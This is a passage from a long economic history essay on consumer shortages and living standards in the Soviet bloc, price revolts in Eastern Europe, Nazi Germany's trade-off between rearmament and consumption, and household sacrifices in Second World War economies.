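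There is good evidence for this explanation in the case of food. Kim found that subsidies to hold down retail prices rose from 4% of Soviet state spending in 1965 to 20% in the late 1980s. These subsidies worsened shortages because cheap food left households with more money to spend on other goods, and the cost of the subsidies increased the government's budget deficit. In 1988 the CIA judged that abolishing food subsidies would by itself balance the Soviet budget, but that the leadership feared unrest like Poland's.

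Concern for the poor or fear of protest doesn't explain why the state also kept cars cheap for decades, since cars were luxuries. Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny suggested that officials wanted shortages because shortages let them collect bribes. In the example above, suppose each car costs 5,000 to make and the official price just covers that. If officials release all 100 cars, they can demand up to 4,000 in bribes on each, or 400,000 in total. If they release only 60 and buyers will then pay 13,000, they can collect 8,000 on each, or 480,000. Officials who can keep bribes but not profits would therefore hold down both price and output. However, *Plan, siphoning and corruption in the Soviet command economy* (Harrison and Kim, 2001) found that evidence from Soviet archives did not support this theory.

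Low prices must explain the queues for goods that only households bought, because families had hard budgets and some price would have been high enough to end the queue. For steel or lorries, Kornai's explanation is stronger, because a higher price doesn't deter a firm that expects the state to cover its losses. Both households and firms bought many goods, such as paint and petrol. Poland freed most prices in January 1990 and goods soon reappeared in the shops, but its government also cut subsidies and tightened credit to firms, so this is consistent with both explanations.

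Ending the queue by raising prices would not have given consumers control over production. If the state had charged 9,000 for a car, it would have received the extra 4,000 and could have spent it on tanks. The same 100 cars would have gone to the people willing to pay most, instead of to those who had waited longest or knew the right official.

### The dispute over excess demand

Even if particular goods were scarce, it isn't obvious that households had more money overall than they could spend. The economists Richard Portes and David Winter tested this in 1980 with data from Czechoslovakia, East Germany, Hungary and Poland. They estimated what households wanted to spend on consumer goods, given their incomes and savings, and what planners wanted to supply. Actual purchases then had to equal the smaller of the two:

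purchases = the lesser of household demand and planned supply

If households want to buy 105 and planners supply 100, households buy 100 and save the other 5 against their will. If households want only 95, they buy 95 and 5 go unsold. The statistics record only purchases, so the economists inferred whether demand or supply had limited purchases each year from how purchases moved with incomes and with the variables that influenced planners. They rejected the common view that these countries had permanent excess demand for consumer goods as a whole. In many years the estimates suggested excess supply.

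*Macroeconomic Planning and Disequilibrium* (Winter, Quandt and colleagues, 1987) developed the method further with a four-equation model of Poland from 1955 to 1980 that accounted for how planners formed their plans. Portes and Anna Santorum applied a related test to China from 1954 to 1983 and found a mixture of excess demand and excess supply. Their model also allowed for shortages of some goods while others went unsold.

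Kornai objected to adding markets together to compare total supply with total demand. If shops are short of 100 roubles' worth of meat and have 100 roubles' worth of unwanted hats, the totals match, but shoppers still can't get the meat they want. He also argued that demand adapts to shortage. A shopper who settles for the wrong shoes has spent her money, so her savings look normal. Someone who knows that cars take ten years to arrive may never join the waiting list. An estimate of demand based on what people bought will therefore miss some of what they wanted. Kornai preferred to measure shortage directly, from queues, waiting lists and how often buyers had to settle for something else.

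The two sides were partly measuring different things. Portes and his co-authors asked whether households as a group had too much money for the goods on sale, which matters for inflation and forced saving. Their finding could be true even if shoppers constantly failed to find what they wanted, so it does little to show that production followed consumers' wishes.

For the Soviet Union there is also better evidence of overall excess demand. Studies from the 1970s and 1980 found no sign of shortage in Soviet saving behaviour, but they had poor data. Kim (1997), in *Soviet Household Saving Function*, used archival figures for 1965–89 and found that shortages did affect how much households saved. Households therefore probably kept some of the money in their savings accounts because they couldn't find what they wanted to buy.

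### Farm markets and the second economy

Buyers had more influence outside the state shops. Collective farmers could legally sell produce from their household plots at town markets, where supply and demand set the price. If townspeople paid more for tomatoes than for cabbages, a farmer had a reason to grow more tomatoes. A dressmaker who worked privately in the evenings made what her customers ordered.

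Economists call this activity, together with illegal production and trade, the second economy. Some people bought scarce goods at the official price and resold them for more. Factory managers used unofficial fixers to find materials. Workers took cloth, petrol and spare parts from their workplaces, so households got goods that planners had meant for other uses.

The second economy could have eased shortages by supplying extra goods and absorbing money people couldn't spend in state shops, or worsened them by drawing goods and materials out of the official economy. *Shortages and the Informal Economy in the Soviet Republics* (Kim and Shida, 2014) tested these possibilities with data from all 15 republics for 1965–89. It used household budget surveys to calculate informal-market spending relative to each republic's output, and measured shortage as households' disposable money income divided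 by the value of the goods held in state and co-operative shops.

Kim and Shida compared each republic with itself over time and found that shortages and the second economy reinforced each other. The connection was stronger in Russia and Ukraine than in Central Asia, although the second economy itself was larger in Central Asia and the Caucasus than in the Baltic republics. They conclude that the planned economy was unstable in the long run, because informal markets would gradually replace it. Their measure understates shortages when unwanted goods pile up unsold. Private trade mostly responded to demand for food, services and small goods, since private producers could not open large factories.

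### Unsold goods and slack work

Shoppers could also refuse to buy. This had little effect when people were desperate for any coat, but it mattered more as incomes rose. By the early 1960s, Soviet shops had large stocks of clothing that nobody wanted. These refusals changed production only because the government chose to respond, in 1964, by letting two clothing firms, Bolshevichka in Moscow and Mayak in Gorky, plan their output from shops' orders.

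People could also respond to empty shops as workers. Some economists argued that if extra pay buys nothing, people will work less, which reduces output and leaves the shops even emptier. Kim and Shida note two objections, that strict rules and harsh penalties kept Soviet workers from freely cutting their hours, and that the second economy gave them somewhere to spend their money. But a worker who can't cut his hours can still work slowly, leave work to queue at shops, or save his energy for a private job in the evening.

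Planners had a practical reason to care about consumption, even if they ignored consumers' tastes. Feiwel reports that neglect of housing had already harmed productivity during the industrialisation drive. In 1967 the Soviet economist Albert Vainshtein argued similarly against the doctrine that producer goods must always grow faster than consumer goods, warning that declining consumption standards would make workers less productive.

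## Why did Soviet-bloc governments begin to give consumption more weight?

Georgy Malenkov became Soviet premier when Stalin died in March 1953. That August, in *The "New Course" in Agriculture* (Malenkov, 1953), he aimed to create an abundance of food within two or three years. His government gave more support to farming and the consumer industries. It also raised people's purchasing power by cutting shop prices, halving its annual borrowing from the public, reducing the tax on peasants' household plots and paying farms more for some of their produce.

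The shift in investment was small. According to CIA's *From the January Plenum to the July Plenum (1955)* (1958), heavy industry's share of planned state investment fell from 55% in 1953 to 53% in 1954, while the share of light, food and local industry rose from 5% to 8.5%. Heavy industry still received six times as much at the height of the consumer goods programme. Malenkov hoped to pay for the programme mostly by raising total investment and partly by cutting military spending. Output of consumer goods grew by about 13% in 1954, almost as fast as output of producer goods.

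Malenkov lost the premiership in February 1955, and the party denounced economists who wanted light industry to grow faster than heavy industry. Much of this was a power struggle, which the party leader, Nikita Khrushchev, won. But the programme also had real problems. Farm output grew too slowly to supply the food and cloth that people could now afford, so higher pay led to emptier shops. Khrushchev complained to a foreign diplomat that Malenkov had created demand without the capacity to meet it. West Germany was also about to rearm, which strengthened the case for military industry.

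The reversal was only partial. In the 1955 plan, heavy industry's share of investment rose back to 56%, but light, food and local industry kept about 7%, and most of the concessions to peasants survived.

### Khrushchev's flats and American meat

Khrushchev made his largest change in housing, which took 23.5% of all Soviet capital investment in 1956–60, a record share according to Siegelbaum's *Housing Construction under Khrushchev*. Builders saved money by putting up prefabricated blocks of four or five storeys. Residents called them *khrushcheby*, a pun on the Russian word for slums, but the blocks gave many families their first kitchen and bathroom of their own. In 1960, neighbours in Novosibirsk wrote to a newspaper about a pensioner and party member of thirty years who had been living in the bathroom of a shared flat since 1956.

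Living space per person in towns grew from 8.8 square metres in 1961 to 13.0 in 1980. In 1961 the party promised to end the housing shortage within ten years, but it did not come close. In 1965 more than half of the people living in flats in Leningrad still shared a kitchen and bathroom with other families.

The housing promise was part of a new party programme, in which Khrushchev also pledged to overtake American output per head by 1970. The programme was backed by detailed targets for what people would eat and own. *Building communism by numbers*, by Fokin, Pivovarov and Brandenberger, reports that planners wanted annual meat consumption to rise from about 32 kg per person in 1958 to 85 kg in 1975, and egg consumption from 113 to 394. Official figures reproduced in Marxists Internet Archive's *Annual Per Capita Consumption* (2000), which may use a broader definition of meat, show that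 meat consumption rose from 39.5 kg in 1960 to 47 kg in 1969, and egg consumption from 118 to 148.

### More goods, but a smaller share

Consumption's share of the Soviet economy kept falling after Stalin's death. Ofer's *Soviet Economic Growth* puts it at 64% of national product in 1950 and 55% in 1980. These figures include free education and health care; household consumption alone was about 50%, against 60–65% in a typical Western country. Part of the fall reflects lower turnover taxes and higher subsidies, which reduced the recorded value of what households bought. But the volume of consumption also grew more slowly than output for most of the period.

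From about 1960, investment stayed at 27–29% of national product at current prices, so its share did not fall to allow more household consumption. Defence's share rose from perhaps less than 10% in the late 1950s to 15–17% in the early 1980s.

Even so, ordinary people's lives changed a great deal. Between 1950 and 1980, Soviet household consumption per head grew slightly faster than the Western European average, though from a much lower level. In 1976, total consumption per head was still just over a third of the American level. Soviet officials expected one refrigerator for every five urban households by 1965, according to the CIA's *Household Appliances in the USSR during the Seven Year Plan 1959-65*. By 1981, about 65% of all Soviet households had one, compared with 80% in Poland and more than 90% in the United States, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Soviet Life* (1985).

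East Germany did better. The table gives official figures from the yearbook *Statistisches Jahrbuch DDR 1987* (1987).

| Goods per 100 East German households | 1955 | 1970 | 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refrigerators | 0.4 | 56.4 | 99 |
| Washing machines | 0.5 | 53.6 | 80.4 |
| Televisions | 1.2 | 69.1 | 88.1 |
| Cars | 0.2 | 15.6 | 36.8 |

### Hungary after 1956

Hungary's government turned to consumption after the revolution of 1956. Soviet troops crushed the uprising, and the new leader, János Kádár, had hundreds of its participants executed. His government also raised incomes by 20%, and then by 3–4% a year until the late 1970s, according to a history excerpted by Far Outliers (2025). The number of flats grew by half between 1960 and 1980.

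Car ownership in Hungary rose from 3 per 1,000 people in 1960 to 156 in 1988, and television ownership from 10 per 1,000 to 276 in 1987, according to *Central Europe since 1945*. Britain had 349 cars per 1,000 people in 1988, so Hungary was still far behind, but Hungarians who remembered the early 1950s could see the difference. Kádár stayed in power until 1988 without another mass revolt.

That sequence suggests that Hungarians accepted the regime in return for a better life. But they could just as easily have accepted it because the executions had shown them that they could be killed for rebelling.

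### Five revolts over pay and prices

A work norm is the amount a worker must produce to earn the standard wage. If it rises by 10%, someone on piece rates must produce 10% more for the same pay. A rise in food prices similarly reduces what an hour's work will buy. Governments tried both, and the table shows what happened in the best-known cases.

| Revolt | Trigger | Scale | Deaths | Did the government withdraw the rise? |
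|---|---|---|---|---|
| East Germany, June 1953 | Higher work norms | 1–1.5 million demonstrators | 55 to more than 125 | Yes, on the first day |
| Novocherkassk, Soviet Union, June 1962 | Meat up 30%, butter up 25%; lower piece rates | 5,000–12,000 demonstrators | About 24, plus 7 executed | No |
| Poland, December 1970 | Steep rises in food prices | Strikes and riots in four northern cities | 44 | Yes, but only after another strike in February 1971 |
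| Poland, June 1976 | Meat up 70%, sugar up 100% | Strikes in many towns, riots in Radom | 2, in an accident | Yes, within about a day |
| Poland, summer 1980 | Dearer meat | 50,000 strikers around Lublin by mid-July, then several hundred thousand nationwide | None | Mostly not, but strikers won higher pay |

East Germany's government conceded too late to stop the protests of June 1953. Building workers in East Berlin walked out on 16 June, and the government withdrew its increase in work quotas that day. By the next morning the protest had spread across the country, and many demonstrators wanted free elections. The Soviet army used tanks to put down the protests.

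Workers at a locomotive factory in Novocherkassk, in southern Russia, went on strike when the price rise took effect. Troops fired on demonstrators the next day. Courts imprisoned more than a hundred people, and the authorities kept the massacre secret.

The Soviet government kept the higher prices despite the strike at Novocherkassk, but it did not raise the standard state price of meat again until 1991, even though the cost of producing meat rose enormously. This long freeze is stronger evidence that Soviet leaders feared unrest than a quick concession would have been, because they kept paying for the freeze for almost thirty years.

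Polish workers had more success. The army put 27,000 soldiers and 550 tanks on the streets in December 1970, and the party replaced its leader, Władysław Gomułka, with Edward Gierek. Gierek's government at first kept the price rise, but cancelled it in February 1971, within days of a strike by textile workers in Łódź, most of them women.

The strikers in Łódź had leverage because the country needed the cloth they made, and soldiers could not run the looms. Polish strikers made fuller use of that leverage in 1980, when they occupied their workplaces instead of marching in the streets, where soldiers could shoot them. The government could not easily storm a shipyard without losing the ships and the people who knew how to build them. It let the workers form Solidarity, the first independent trade union in the Soviet bloc.

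This kind of leverage has limits. In December 1981 the Polish army imposed martial law, arrested Solidarity's leaders and put major factories under military control. Two months later the government raised food prices far more than it had dared to in 1970, 1976 or 1980.

### The cost of frozen prices

After 1953 Stalin's successors raised the low prices the state paid farms, partly to get peasants to produce more. The 1962 price rise was meant to pass some of this cost on to shoppers. Once leaders were afraid to raise prices again, the state budget had to cover the difference between what farms were paid and what shoppers were charged.

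Suppose the state sells 100 kg of meat at 2 roubles per kilogram, and each kilogram costs it 2.50. The subsidy is 50 roubles. If the cost rises to 4 roubles per kilogram and people buy 150 kg, the subsidy is 300 roubles, six times as much, although sales have risen by only half. This is roughly how food subsidies grew to a fifth of Soviet state spending by the late 1980s. Rising wages made the problem worse, since families with more money wanted more meat at the old price.

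Producing a kilogram of meat takes several kilograms of grain, so governments that promised more meat also needed more grain. In the early 1930s the Soviet Union had exported grain to buy machines while peasants starved, and in 1953 Khrushchev boasted that it had enough wheat to export. It made its first large purchases abroad after the bad harvest of 1963. By the early 1980s it was importing more than 30 million tonnes of grain a year to feed livestock, and it paid for this largely with oil and gold.

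Poland had less to sell, so Gierek borrowed from Western banks and governments, planning to buy modern machinery and repay the loans with exports. Wages rose by 41% between 1971 and 1975, while basic food prices stayed frozen. Exports fell short, and foreign debt grew from about $1 billion to more than $20 billion over the decade. The government needed higher food prices to reduce demand and free goods for export, but its attempts to impose them set off the strikes of 1976 and 1980. Romania, which also had large debts, repaid them in the 1980s by cutting household consumption.

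### Did rulers trade consumption for obedience?

Many scholars describe these policies as a social contract. *The Social Contract Revisited* (Cook and Dimitrov, 2017) examines a version in which the regime provided secure jobs, social services, subsidised housing and consumer goods, and citizens stayed quiet in return. The economist James Millar used the name "Little Deal" for a similar arrangement under Leonid Brezhnev, who replaced Khrushchev in 1964. *The Little Deal* (Seventeen Moments in Soviet History) adds that Brezhnev's government tolerated small-scale private dealing.

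The idea is hard to test, because a government that provides cheap bread and faces no protests might have had no protests anyway. The political scientist Linda Cook looked for moments when leaders had to commit more resources or give up another policy they wanted in order to keep the supposed contract. She studied job security, stable shop prices and subsidies for social services, and concluded that the thesis holds for the Brezhnev years. Cook concedes in The Moscow Times' *The Dynamic Side of the Leonid Brezhnev Era* (2011) that the word "contract" is misleading, since Soviet citizens never had a choice about accepting it.

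Fear of revolt does not fully explain the change. Stalin's government cut the prices of food and consumer goods every spring from 1949, with help from budget subsidies, according to *Stalin's Doctrine of Price Reductions during the Second World War*. It faced no wave of strikes at the time. The promises in the 1961 programme also had a long history. Fokin and colleagues found drafts from 1938 and 1947 that promised free bread or an end to the housing shortage, and that compared Soviet output per head with that of the leading capitalist countries. Communists had always claimed that their system would make workers better off. Once heavy industry was in place, they had fewer excuses for delay, and the comparison with American living standards was embarrassing.

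These drafts are good evidence of what party leaders thought they ought to promise, but weaker evidence of why they later funded those promises. Stalin never adopted any of the drafts. Large sums went to housing and farming only after his death, when his successors had reduced the power of the political police and needed other ways to get people to cooperate.

Leaders also wanted people to work harder. CIA analysts thought Malenkov's programme was meant both to win popular support and to raise productivity by giving workers and peasants something to earn money for. The productivity results were disappointing. According to Soviet figures, real wages rose by 37% between 1951 and 1954, but output per worker rose by only 33%. Lazar Kaganovich, one of Stalin's old associates, told a Western diplomat that raising living standards too fast had made people undisciplined.

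The desire to motivate workers explains the higher prices paid to farms better than the frozen prices in shops. A farm paid more for milk has a reason to produce more. Cheap meat benefits lazy and diligent workers alike, and if the low price empties the shops, both have less reason to earn. A government that cared only about effort would have let food prices rise and paid more to those who worked harder. Keeping prices frozen at such expense makes much more sense if leaders were worried about what angry workers would do.

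Despite their worries, leaders still put other goals ahead of consumption. When Soviet growth slowed in the 1970s, planners cut consumption growth before other goals, according to Ofer, and by the early 1980s consumption per head was rising by only about 1% a year. They protected jobs and food prices but let improvements in living standards dwindle. Polish workers, whose pay had risen quickly a few years earlier, revolted over this in the early 1980s, while Soviet workers did not.

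## Did Nazi Germany rearm at the expense of its consumers?

Fear of angry workers is also central to the debate over Nazi Germany. Adolf Hitler took power in January 1933 intending to rearm, but hunger and unrest at home had helped end Germany's last war in 1918. Hermann Göring, who ran the Four-Year Plan to prepare the economy for war, announced in 1936 that "guns will make us powerful; butter will only make us fat", according to History Revealed's *The stomach for the fight*. People have summed up the policy as "guns before butter" ever since, but historians disagree about how much German households gave up.

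At first, Germany had enough idle capacity to produce more arms and more consumer goods. *Kriegswirtschaft und Wirtschaftswunder* (Abelshauser 1999) reports that industrial output had fallen to little more than half its 1928 level and that firms were replacing only a third of the equipment that wore out. *Guns and Butter* (Spoerer and Streb 2013) puts unemployment in the winter of 1932–33 at 7.6 million, almost a quarter of the labour force, including people missing from the official register. The government could therefore hire men to build barracks without taking them from shoe factories. By about 1936 Germany had full employment, and most additional barracks builders had to come from other jobs.

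The table shows gross national product (GNP, a measure similar to GDP) and military spending in billions of reichsmarks, both from the student journal *Populo Spring 2019*. The household saving rates are from Spoerer and Streb.

| Year | GNP | Military spending | Military share of GNP | All other output | Household saving rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1933 | 59 | 1.9 | 3.2% | 57.1 | 2.5% |
| 1934 | 67 | 4.1 | 6.1% | 62.9 | 5.0% |
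| 1935 | 74 | 6.0 | 8.1% | 68.0 | 5.6% |
| 1936 | 83 | 10.8 | 13.0% | 72.2 | 4.2% |
| 1937 | 93 | 11.7 | 12.6% | 81.3 | 5.4% |
| 1938 | 105 | 17.2 | 16.4% | 87.8 | 8.2% |
| 1939 | 130 | 30.0 | 23.1% | 100.0 | – |

Military spending took a third of the increase in output between 1933 and 1938, and half of the increase in the following year. Britain, by comparison, spent 8% of its GNP on the military in 1938. Germany annexed Austria that year, so the last two rows may overstate its growth.

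Household consumption is harder to measure, but investment figures allow a rough estimate. Fremdling and Staeglin (2016), in *The impact of work creation, rearmament, public and private investment on production*, report that investment rose from just over 4 billion marks in 1932 to about 19 billion in 1938. If investment in 1933 was close to its 1932 level, about 90% of output that year was left for household consumption and civilian government services after investment and military spending. In 1938 only 65–70% was left, depending on how many barracks and airfields are counted as both investment and military spending. Household consumption therefore probably fell substantially as a share of output, even though households were spending more marks than in 1933.

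### How the government held spending down

The government abolished independent trade unions in May 1933 and then kept wage rates from rising. According to Snowden's *War For Growth*, wages fell from 64% of national income in 1932 to 59% in 1936. Some of this fall is normal in a recovery, since profits collapse in a slump and then return. The economic historian Albrecht Ritschl, in a paper quoted in Woods's *Hitler was not a good economist*, says that the government kept taxes at their high depression levels and that consumer spending grew more slowly than national product.

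Officials also urged people to save, but would not offer them higher interest because the state was the largest borrower. Banks and insurance companies lent the government much of what people saved. But forced saving was a minor part of the German method before the war. The saving rate stayed below its late-1920s average of 7% until 1938. A rise in the rate from 2.5% to 8.2% would lower the consumption share by only about 6% of its starting value, so most of the fall must have come from households receiving a smaller share of output.

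The government hid some of its borrowing by paying arms makers with Mefo bills, which did not appear in the published budget. A firm that had delivered aircraft engines, for example, would draw up a bill for payment at a later date, which Mefo, a shell company, agreed to pay and the state guaranteed. The firm could hold the bill and earn interest, or sell it to a bank, which could sell it to the central bank for newly created money. Hjalmar Schacht, whom Hitler put in charge of the central bank in March 1933, was willing to supply whatever sums job creation and rearmament required.

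Creating money in this way would normally push up prices once the economy reached full employment, so the government tightened price controls. It also limited what people could buy. Germany had defaulted on most of its foreign debt by 1933, as Ritschl (2012) recounts in *Reparations, Deficits, and Debt Default*, and could no longer borrow abroad to pay for imports. Officials rationed the foreign currency that exporters earned, and whatever was spent on iron ore for the arms industry could not be spent on cotton, coffee or vegetable oil. They also restricted consumer industries' purchases of raw materials and investment in new plant.

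From 1936 the Four-Year Plan directed even more investment towards war, including investment in synthetic oil factories. By 1939 two-thirds of industrial investment went to war-related projects, according to Richard Overy's chapter in Broadberry and Harrison's *The Economics of the Second World War*. In May 1939, 28% of manufacturing workers were filling orders for the armed forces.

### Margarine, rayon and the people's car

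Margarine makers relied on imported oils. To save foreign currency, the government cut their production and made them mix butter into the margarine, which raised its price. It also set up a whaling fleet to supply whale oil as a substitute. Many families who would have preferred margarine had to buy butter, which cost more than twice as much. Spoerer and Streb therefore consider "butter" a poor symbol of what Germans went without. Butter consumption per head was 22% higher in 1937–38 than ten years earlier, while margarine consumption was 15% lower.

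Controlled prices led to queues and black markets. *Sales Clerks at the Brunningen Grocery Store in Munich (1934)*, from German History in Documents and Images, dates the rationing of butter, lard and margarine to January 1937, whereas Spoerer and Streb say the government avoided official rationing until late August 1939. "Rationing" may mean different things in the two accounts, since shops can limit what each customer buys without the state issuing ration cards.

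The government encouraged people to wear rayon instead of cotton, and people often complained about the quality of clothes. New housing got worse too. Price indexes easily miss such declines in quality, so official figures probably overstate how well off German consumers were.

The government also promised future consumption in return for saving. From August 1938, savers could put aside 5 marks a week towards a people's car, the Volkswagen. The factory switched to military production in 1939 and none of the savers received a car, according to Seneca Learning's *Change in living standards*. The scheme reduced savers' demand for other goods. Spoerer and Streb suggest that it may help explain why the saving rate rose in 1938, though most working-class families could not afford to take part.

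### Were Germans better off than in the 1920s?

Real disposable income per head was 12% higher in 1937–38 than in 1927–28, even with wage rates held down, because more people had jobs and many worked longer hours. As in the Soviet bloc, though, people could not always spend their income on what they wanted.

Spoerer and Streb compared German diets in three periods. West Germans in 1951 had almost the same real income per head as Germans in 1937–38, but faced far fewer restrictions on what they could buy.

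| Per head, 1927–28 = 100 | 1937–38 | 1951 (West Germany) |
|---|---|---|
| Real disposable income | 112 | 113 |
| Rye flour products | 105 | 65 |
| Wheat flour products | 90 | 108 |
| Fresh fruit | 98 | 145 |
| Tropical fruit | 77 | 128 |
| Meat | 106 | 73 |
| Butter | 122 | 76 |
| Margarine | 85 | 139 |
| All fats | 96 | 97 |

The German diet of 1937–38 included a lot of rye bread and little fruit, but it was not a starvation diet. Nazi-era meat consumption looks high compared with 1951 because the war had depleted West Germany's herds.

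Spoerer and Streb also tested whether people liked what they were eating. A typical worker's household in 1927–28 ate food worth 863 marks a year. At the same prices, the 1935–36 diet would have cost 859 marks. The 1920s household could have afforded the later diet but chose more white bread, beef and fruit instead. If tastes had not changed, households in 1935–36 were eating a diet they liked less, even though average real income had recovered. This inference, which economists call revealed preference, depends on a gap of 4 marks, less than half a per cent, which is smaller than the likely error in the food statistics. The 1937–38 diet would have cost 884 marks, more than the 1920s household spent, so the test can't show which of those two diets people preferred.

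*Feast or famine* gives stronger evidence from the budgets of 4,376 households surveyed in 1927 and 1937. It estimates that this kind of forced substitution was equivalent to a 7% loss of disposable income for average working-class households. If that loss applied to everyone, the 12% rise in real income over ten years would shrink to about 4%, before accounting for poor clothes and housing.

Baten and Wagner (2002), in *Autarchy, Market Disintegration, and Health*, found that death rates in most age groups rose substantially in the mid-1930s, even compared with 1932, the worst year of the depression. Because the rise occurred within age groups, an ageing population can't explain it. They blame reduced food imports, price controls and a shift of spending from public health to rearmament. Infant mortality also rose more in regions that were short of protein. Spoerer and Streb report that physical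 measures of living standards stagnated in Germany in the 1930s while they improved in Western Europe.

### Klein, Overy and Tooze

The American economist Burton Klein argued in 1959 that Germany produced both consumer goods and arms, and fewer arms than people assumed. He had worked for the United States Strategic Bombing Survey, whose economists wanted to know why Germany made so few weapons early in the war. Klein found that by 1937 civilian consumption equalled or passed its previous peak. Until 1936, he argued, unemployed workers and idle factories allowed arms production and consumption to grow together. After that, a big increase in arms would have required cuts in consumption, and he thought the government was unwilling to ask for them.

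Overy rejects the conclusion that rearmament was limited. By his figures, Germany spent 19% of its national income on its armed forces in 1938–39, against 3% in 1914. This excludes the cost of building up war-related industry. In his view, the economy was severely skewed towards war from 1936, at the expense of any further rise in consumption.

The British historian Adam Tooze also thinks Germany committed resources to war on a large scale, but he and Overy disagree about why it got so few weapons in return. Tooze blames shortages of raw materials. Overy replies that Germany had more steel, coal, aluminium and machine tools than Britain, and blames poor planning and an army that kept demanding design changes. Tooze and the aviation historian Lothar Budrass doubt that the industry was so inefficient. They argue that productivity rose steadily as managers and workers gained experience.

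Whichever of them is right, Klein could not infer from low arms output that the government had protected consumers. If a tank takes twice as much labour and steel as it should, households can lose those resources without the army getting many tanks.

Klein's case is much stronger for the years before 1936, but it depends on what would have happened without rearmament. Fremdling and Staeglin estimate that four to five million jobs depended on military spending in 1936. They traced orders for planes and barracks back to the steelworks and mines that supplied them, then added the jobs created when workers spent their wages. They conclude that work creation, public investment and rearmament together were enough to restore full employment. But their model assumes that workers could spend their extra income on the usual goods, which the government was trying to prevent.

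Ritschl's *Deficit spending in the Nazi recovery, 1933–1938* used statistical forecasts and found that government policy played only a minor role in the recovery. Military spending had overtaken civilian work creation by 1934, and the government deliberately held back private demand to make room for it. If the recovery would have happened anyway, households in the mid-1930s were already consuming less than they could have, even though their consumption was rising. Fremdling and Staeglin estimate how many jobs the government's programmes created, but concede that the recovery may not have needed them.

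The answer also depends on the starting year. Abelshauser, who thinks the regime largely succeeded in producing both arms and consumer goods, compares the late 1930s with 1932. Christoph Buchheim, who called the recovery "distorted growth", compares them with the late 1920s. Most Germans probably made Abelshauser's comparison, which helps explain why the regime was popular despite delivering so little consumption. Buchheim's comparison is more useful for judging how much consumption they lost to rearmament, because almost any recovery would have raised consumption above its 1932 level.

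### The memory of 1918

In the 1960s the historian Tim Mason argued that Hitler was afraid to strain working-class living standards because he believed that a social crisis had ended Germany's war effort in 1918. This would explain why the government kept food prices down and put off general rationing until days before the invasion of Poland.

Overy thinks Mason exaggerated the regime's weakness. He believes Hitler wanted more weapons and less consumption, but fell short because the arms industry performed badly. Overy argues in *An Economy Geared to War* that Hitler learned from the First World War to prepare more thoroughly for the next one.

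Judging by the food figures, the government seems to have been willing to disappoint consumers but wary of letting them go hungry. It let fruit, white bread and margarine become scarce while keeping up supplies of potatoes, rye bread and pork. Abelshauser's description of the policy as "as much butter as necessary, as many guns as possible" fits this pattern better than the idea that the government protected consumers or was completely indifferent to food.

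Once the war began, Germany could make people in other countries go hungry instead of its own. In the spring of 1941, officials planning the invasion of the Soviet Union intended to feed the army from Soviet farms and expected millions of people there to starve. Looted food and goods supplemented German rations, though historians disagree about how much of Germany's war spending was covered by plunder. Tooze reports in *Solicitous dictatorship* that the historian Götz Aly put the share at 70%. Hein Klemann, in a chapter of Broadberry and Harrison's book, estimates that occupied countries covered less than 30%. Germany avoided a repeat of the famine conditions of 1918–19, but Greece and the Soviet Union suffered mass starvation.

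## How did war economies cut household spending, and by how much?

In the Second World War, the five largest war economies all gave the military a much bigger share of output than Germany had during its rearmament. The table's figures for military spending and total output come from *The economics of World War II* (Harrison 1998). The last column is a rough calculation of the change in output left for everything else.

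| Country | Years compared | Military share of national income | Total output | Output left for other uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1939 and 1944 | 1% → 45% | +72% | −4% |
| Britain | 1939 and 1943 | 15% → 55% | +26% | −33% |
| Germany | 1939 and 1943 | 23% → 70% | +11% | −57% |
| Soviet Union | 1940 and 1942 | 17% → 61% | −34% | −69% |
| Japan | 1939 and 1944 | 22% → 76% | +3% | −68% |

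American output could grow so much because the country started with idle workers and factories, which Japan lacked. The Japanese figure is the least reliable because it uses current prices and there is no information on how much weapons prices diverged from other prices.

The last column overstates how much households lost, because it includes investment, which governments also cut, and leaves out supplies from abroad. Harrison estimates that net imports, which came from conquered territory, equalled about a sixth of Germany's national income in 1942 and 1943. Britain's were about a tenth of its income in the same years, and part of this was American aid. David Edgerton explains in Broadberry and Harrison's book that Britain also bought food from countries such as Argentina and Australia with sterling that the sellers had to leave in London until the war ended, which in effect forced them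 to save, as British workers had to.

Common estimates are that household consumption per head fell during the war by about 15% in Britain, a quarter or more in Germany and roughly a third in Japan. These estimates use different starting years, so small differences between countries mean little. Harrison estimates that Soviet consumption per worker in 1943 was perhaps three-fifths of its 1940 level. The American figure is in dispute.

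### Why rich countries could divert more

Harrison argues in *The Soviet Union* (Harrison 1998) that a rich country finds it easier to spend half its income on war because it has more left after meeting basic needs. In 1938 output per head, in 1990 dollars, was about $6,100 in the United States, $6,000 in Britain and $5,100 in Germany, but only $2,400 in Japan and $2,200 in the Soviet Union. If bare subsistence costs $1,000 per person a year, the American government could take up to 84% of output before people starved, and the Soviet government only 53%. The true limits are somewhat higher, because military budgets also cover soldiers' food and clothing.

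Poor countries also need most of their workers in farming. On the eve of the war, 57% of Soviet workers were in farming, against 6% in Britain, and each Soviet farm worker produced only a third as much as a worker in another job. Britain could recruit shop assistants without anyone going hungry, but the Red Army had to recruit peasants, whose families and neighbours then had to grow the same amount of food without them.

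War production also leaves peasants with less to buy, so they sell less food to the towns, as Soviet peasants did in the late 1920s. This contributed to the collapse of Russia in the First World War, and China's economy disintegrated after Japan attacked in 1937. Harrison regards the Soviet Union as the exception among poor countries and gives much of the credit to planning, rationing and compulsory procurement. Collectivisation may have added little to growth in the 1930s, but it let the state feed an army in the 1940s by leaving less food for the villages.

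### The Soviet Union in 1942

Between 1940 and 1942, Soviet defence industry output rose 3.7-fold, while farming and civilian industry each shrank by about 60%. The farm workforce fell from 49 million to 24 million as Germany occupied the western regions and the army took men from the rest. By the end of the war, four out of five collective farmers were women, and most worked by hand because the army had taken the horses and tractors.

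The Soviet government had moved too many resources into the war effort. Tank factories need steel, steelworks need coal, and miners need food and heated housing. In the first months after the invasion, the army and the arms factories took workers, power and building materials from everyone else, and the output of steel and fuel fell as steeply as that of consumer goods. Soviet leaders understood the danger by the winter of 1941, but they had few resources to spare, and factories and railways wore out without being replaced.

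Harrison thinks the Soviet Union could not have kept up the effort of 1942 for more than a year. The strain eased because the government had limited military recruitment by November 1942, Soviet forces then won at Stalingrad, and output began to recover. Foreign supplies also helped, reaching 10% of GDP in 1943. If all of those supplies went to the war, the burden on the country's own output fell from 56% of GDP in 1942 to 51% in 1943.

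Rationing covered only about half the population, mainly soldiers and public employees. Bread supplied 80–90% of the calories in the ration. The ration was too small to live on for all but a privileged minority of essential workers, so people had to grow vegetables or buy food at peasant markets, where prices had soared. The total quantity of goods sold in shops and markets had fallen by almost two-thirds.

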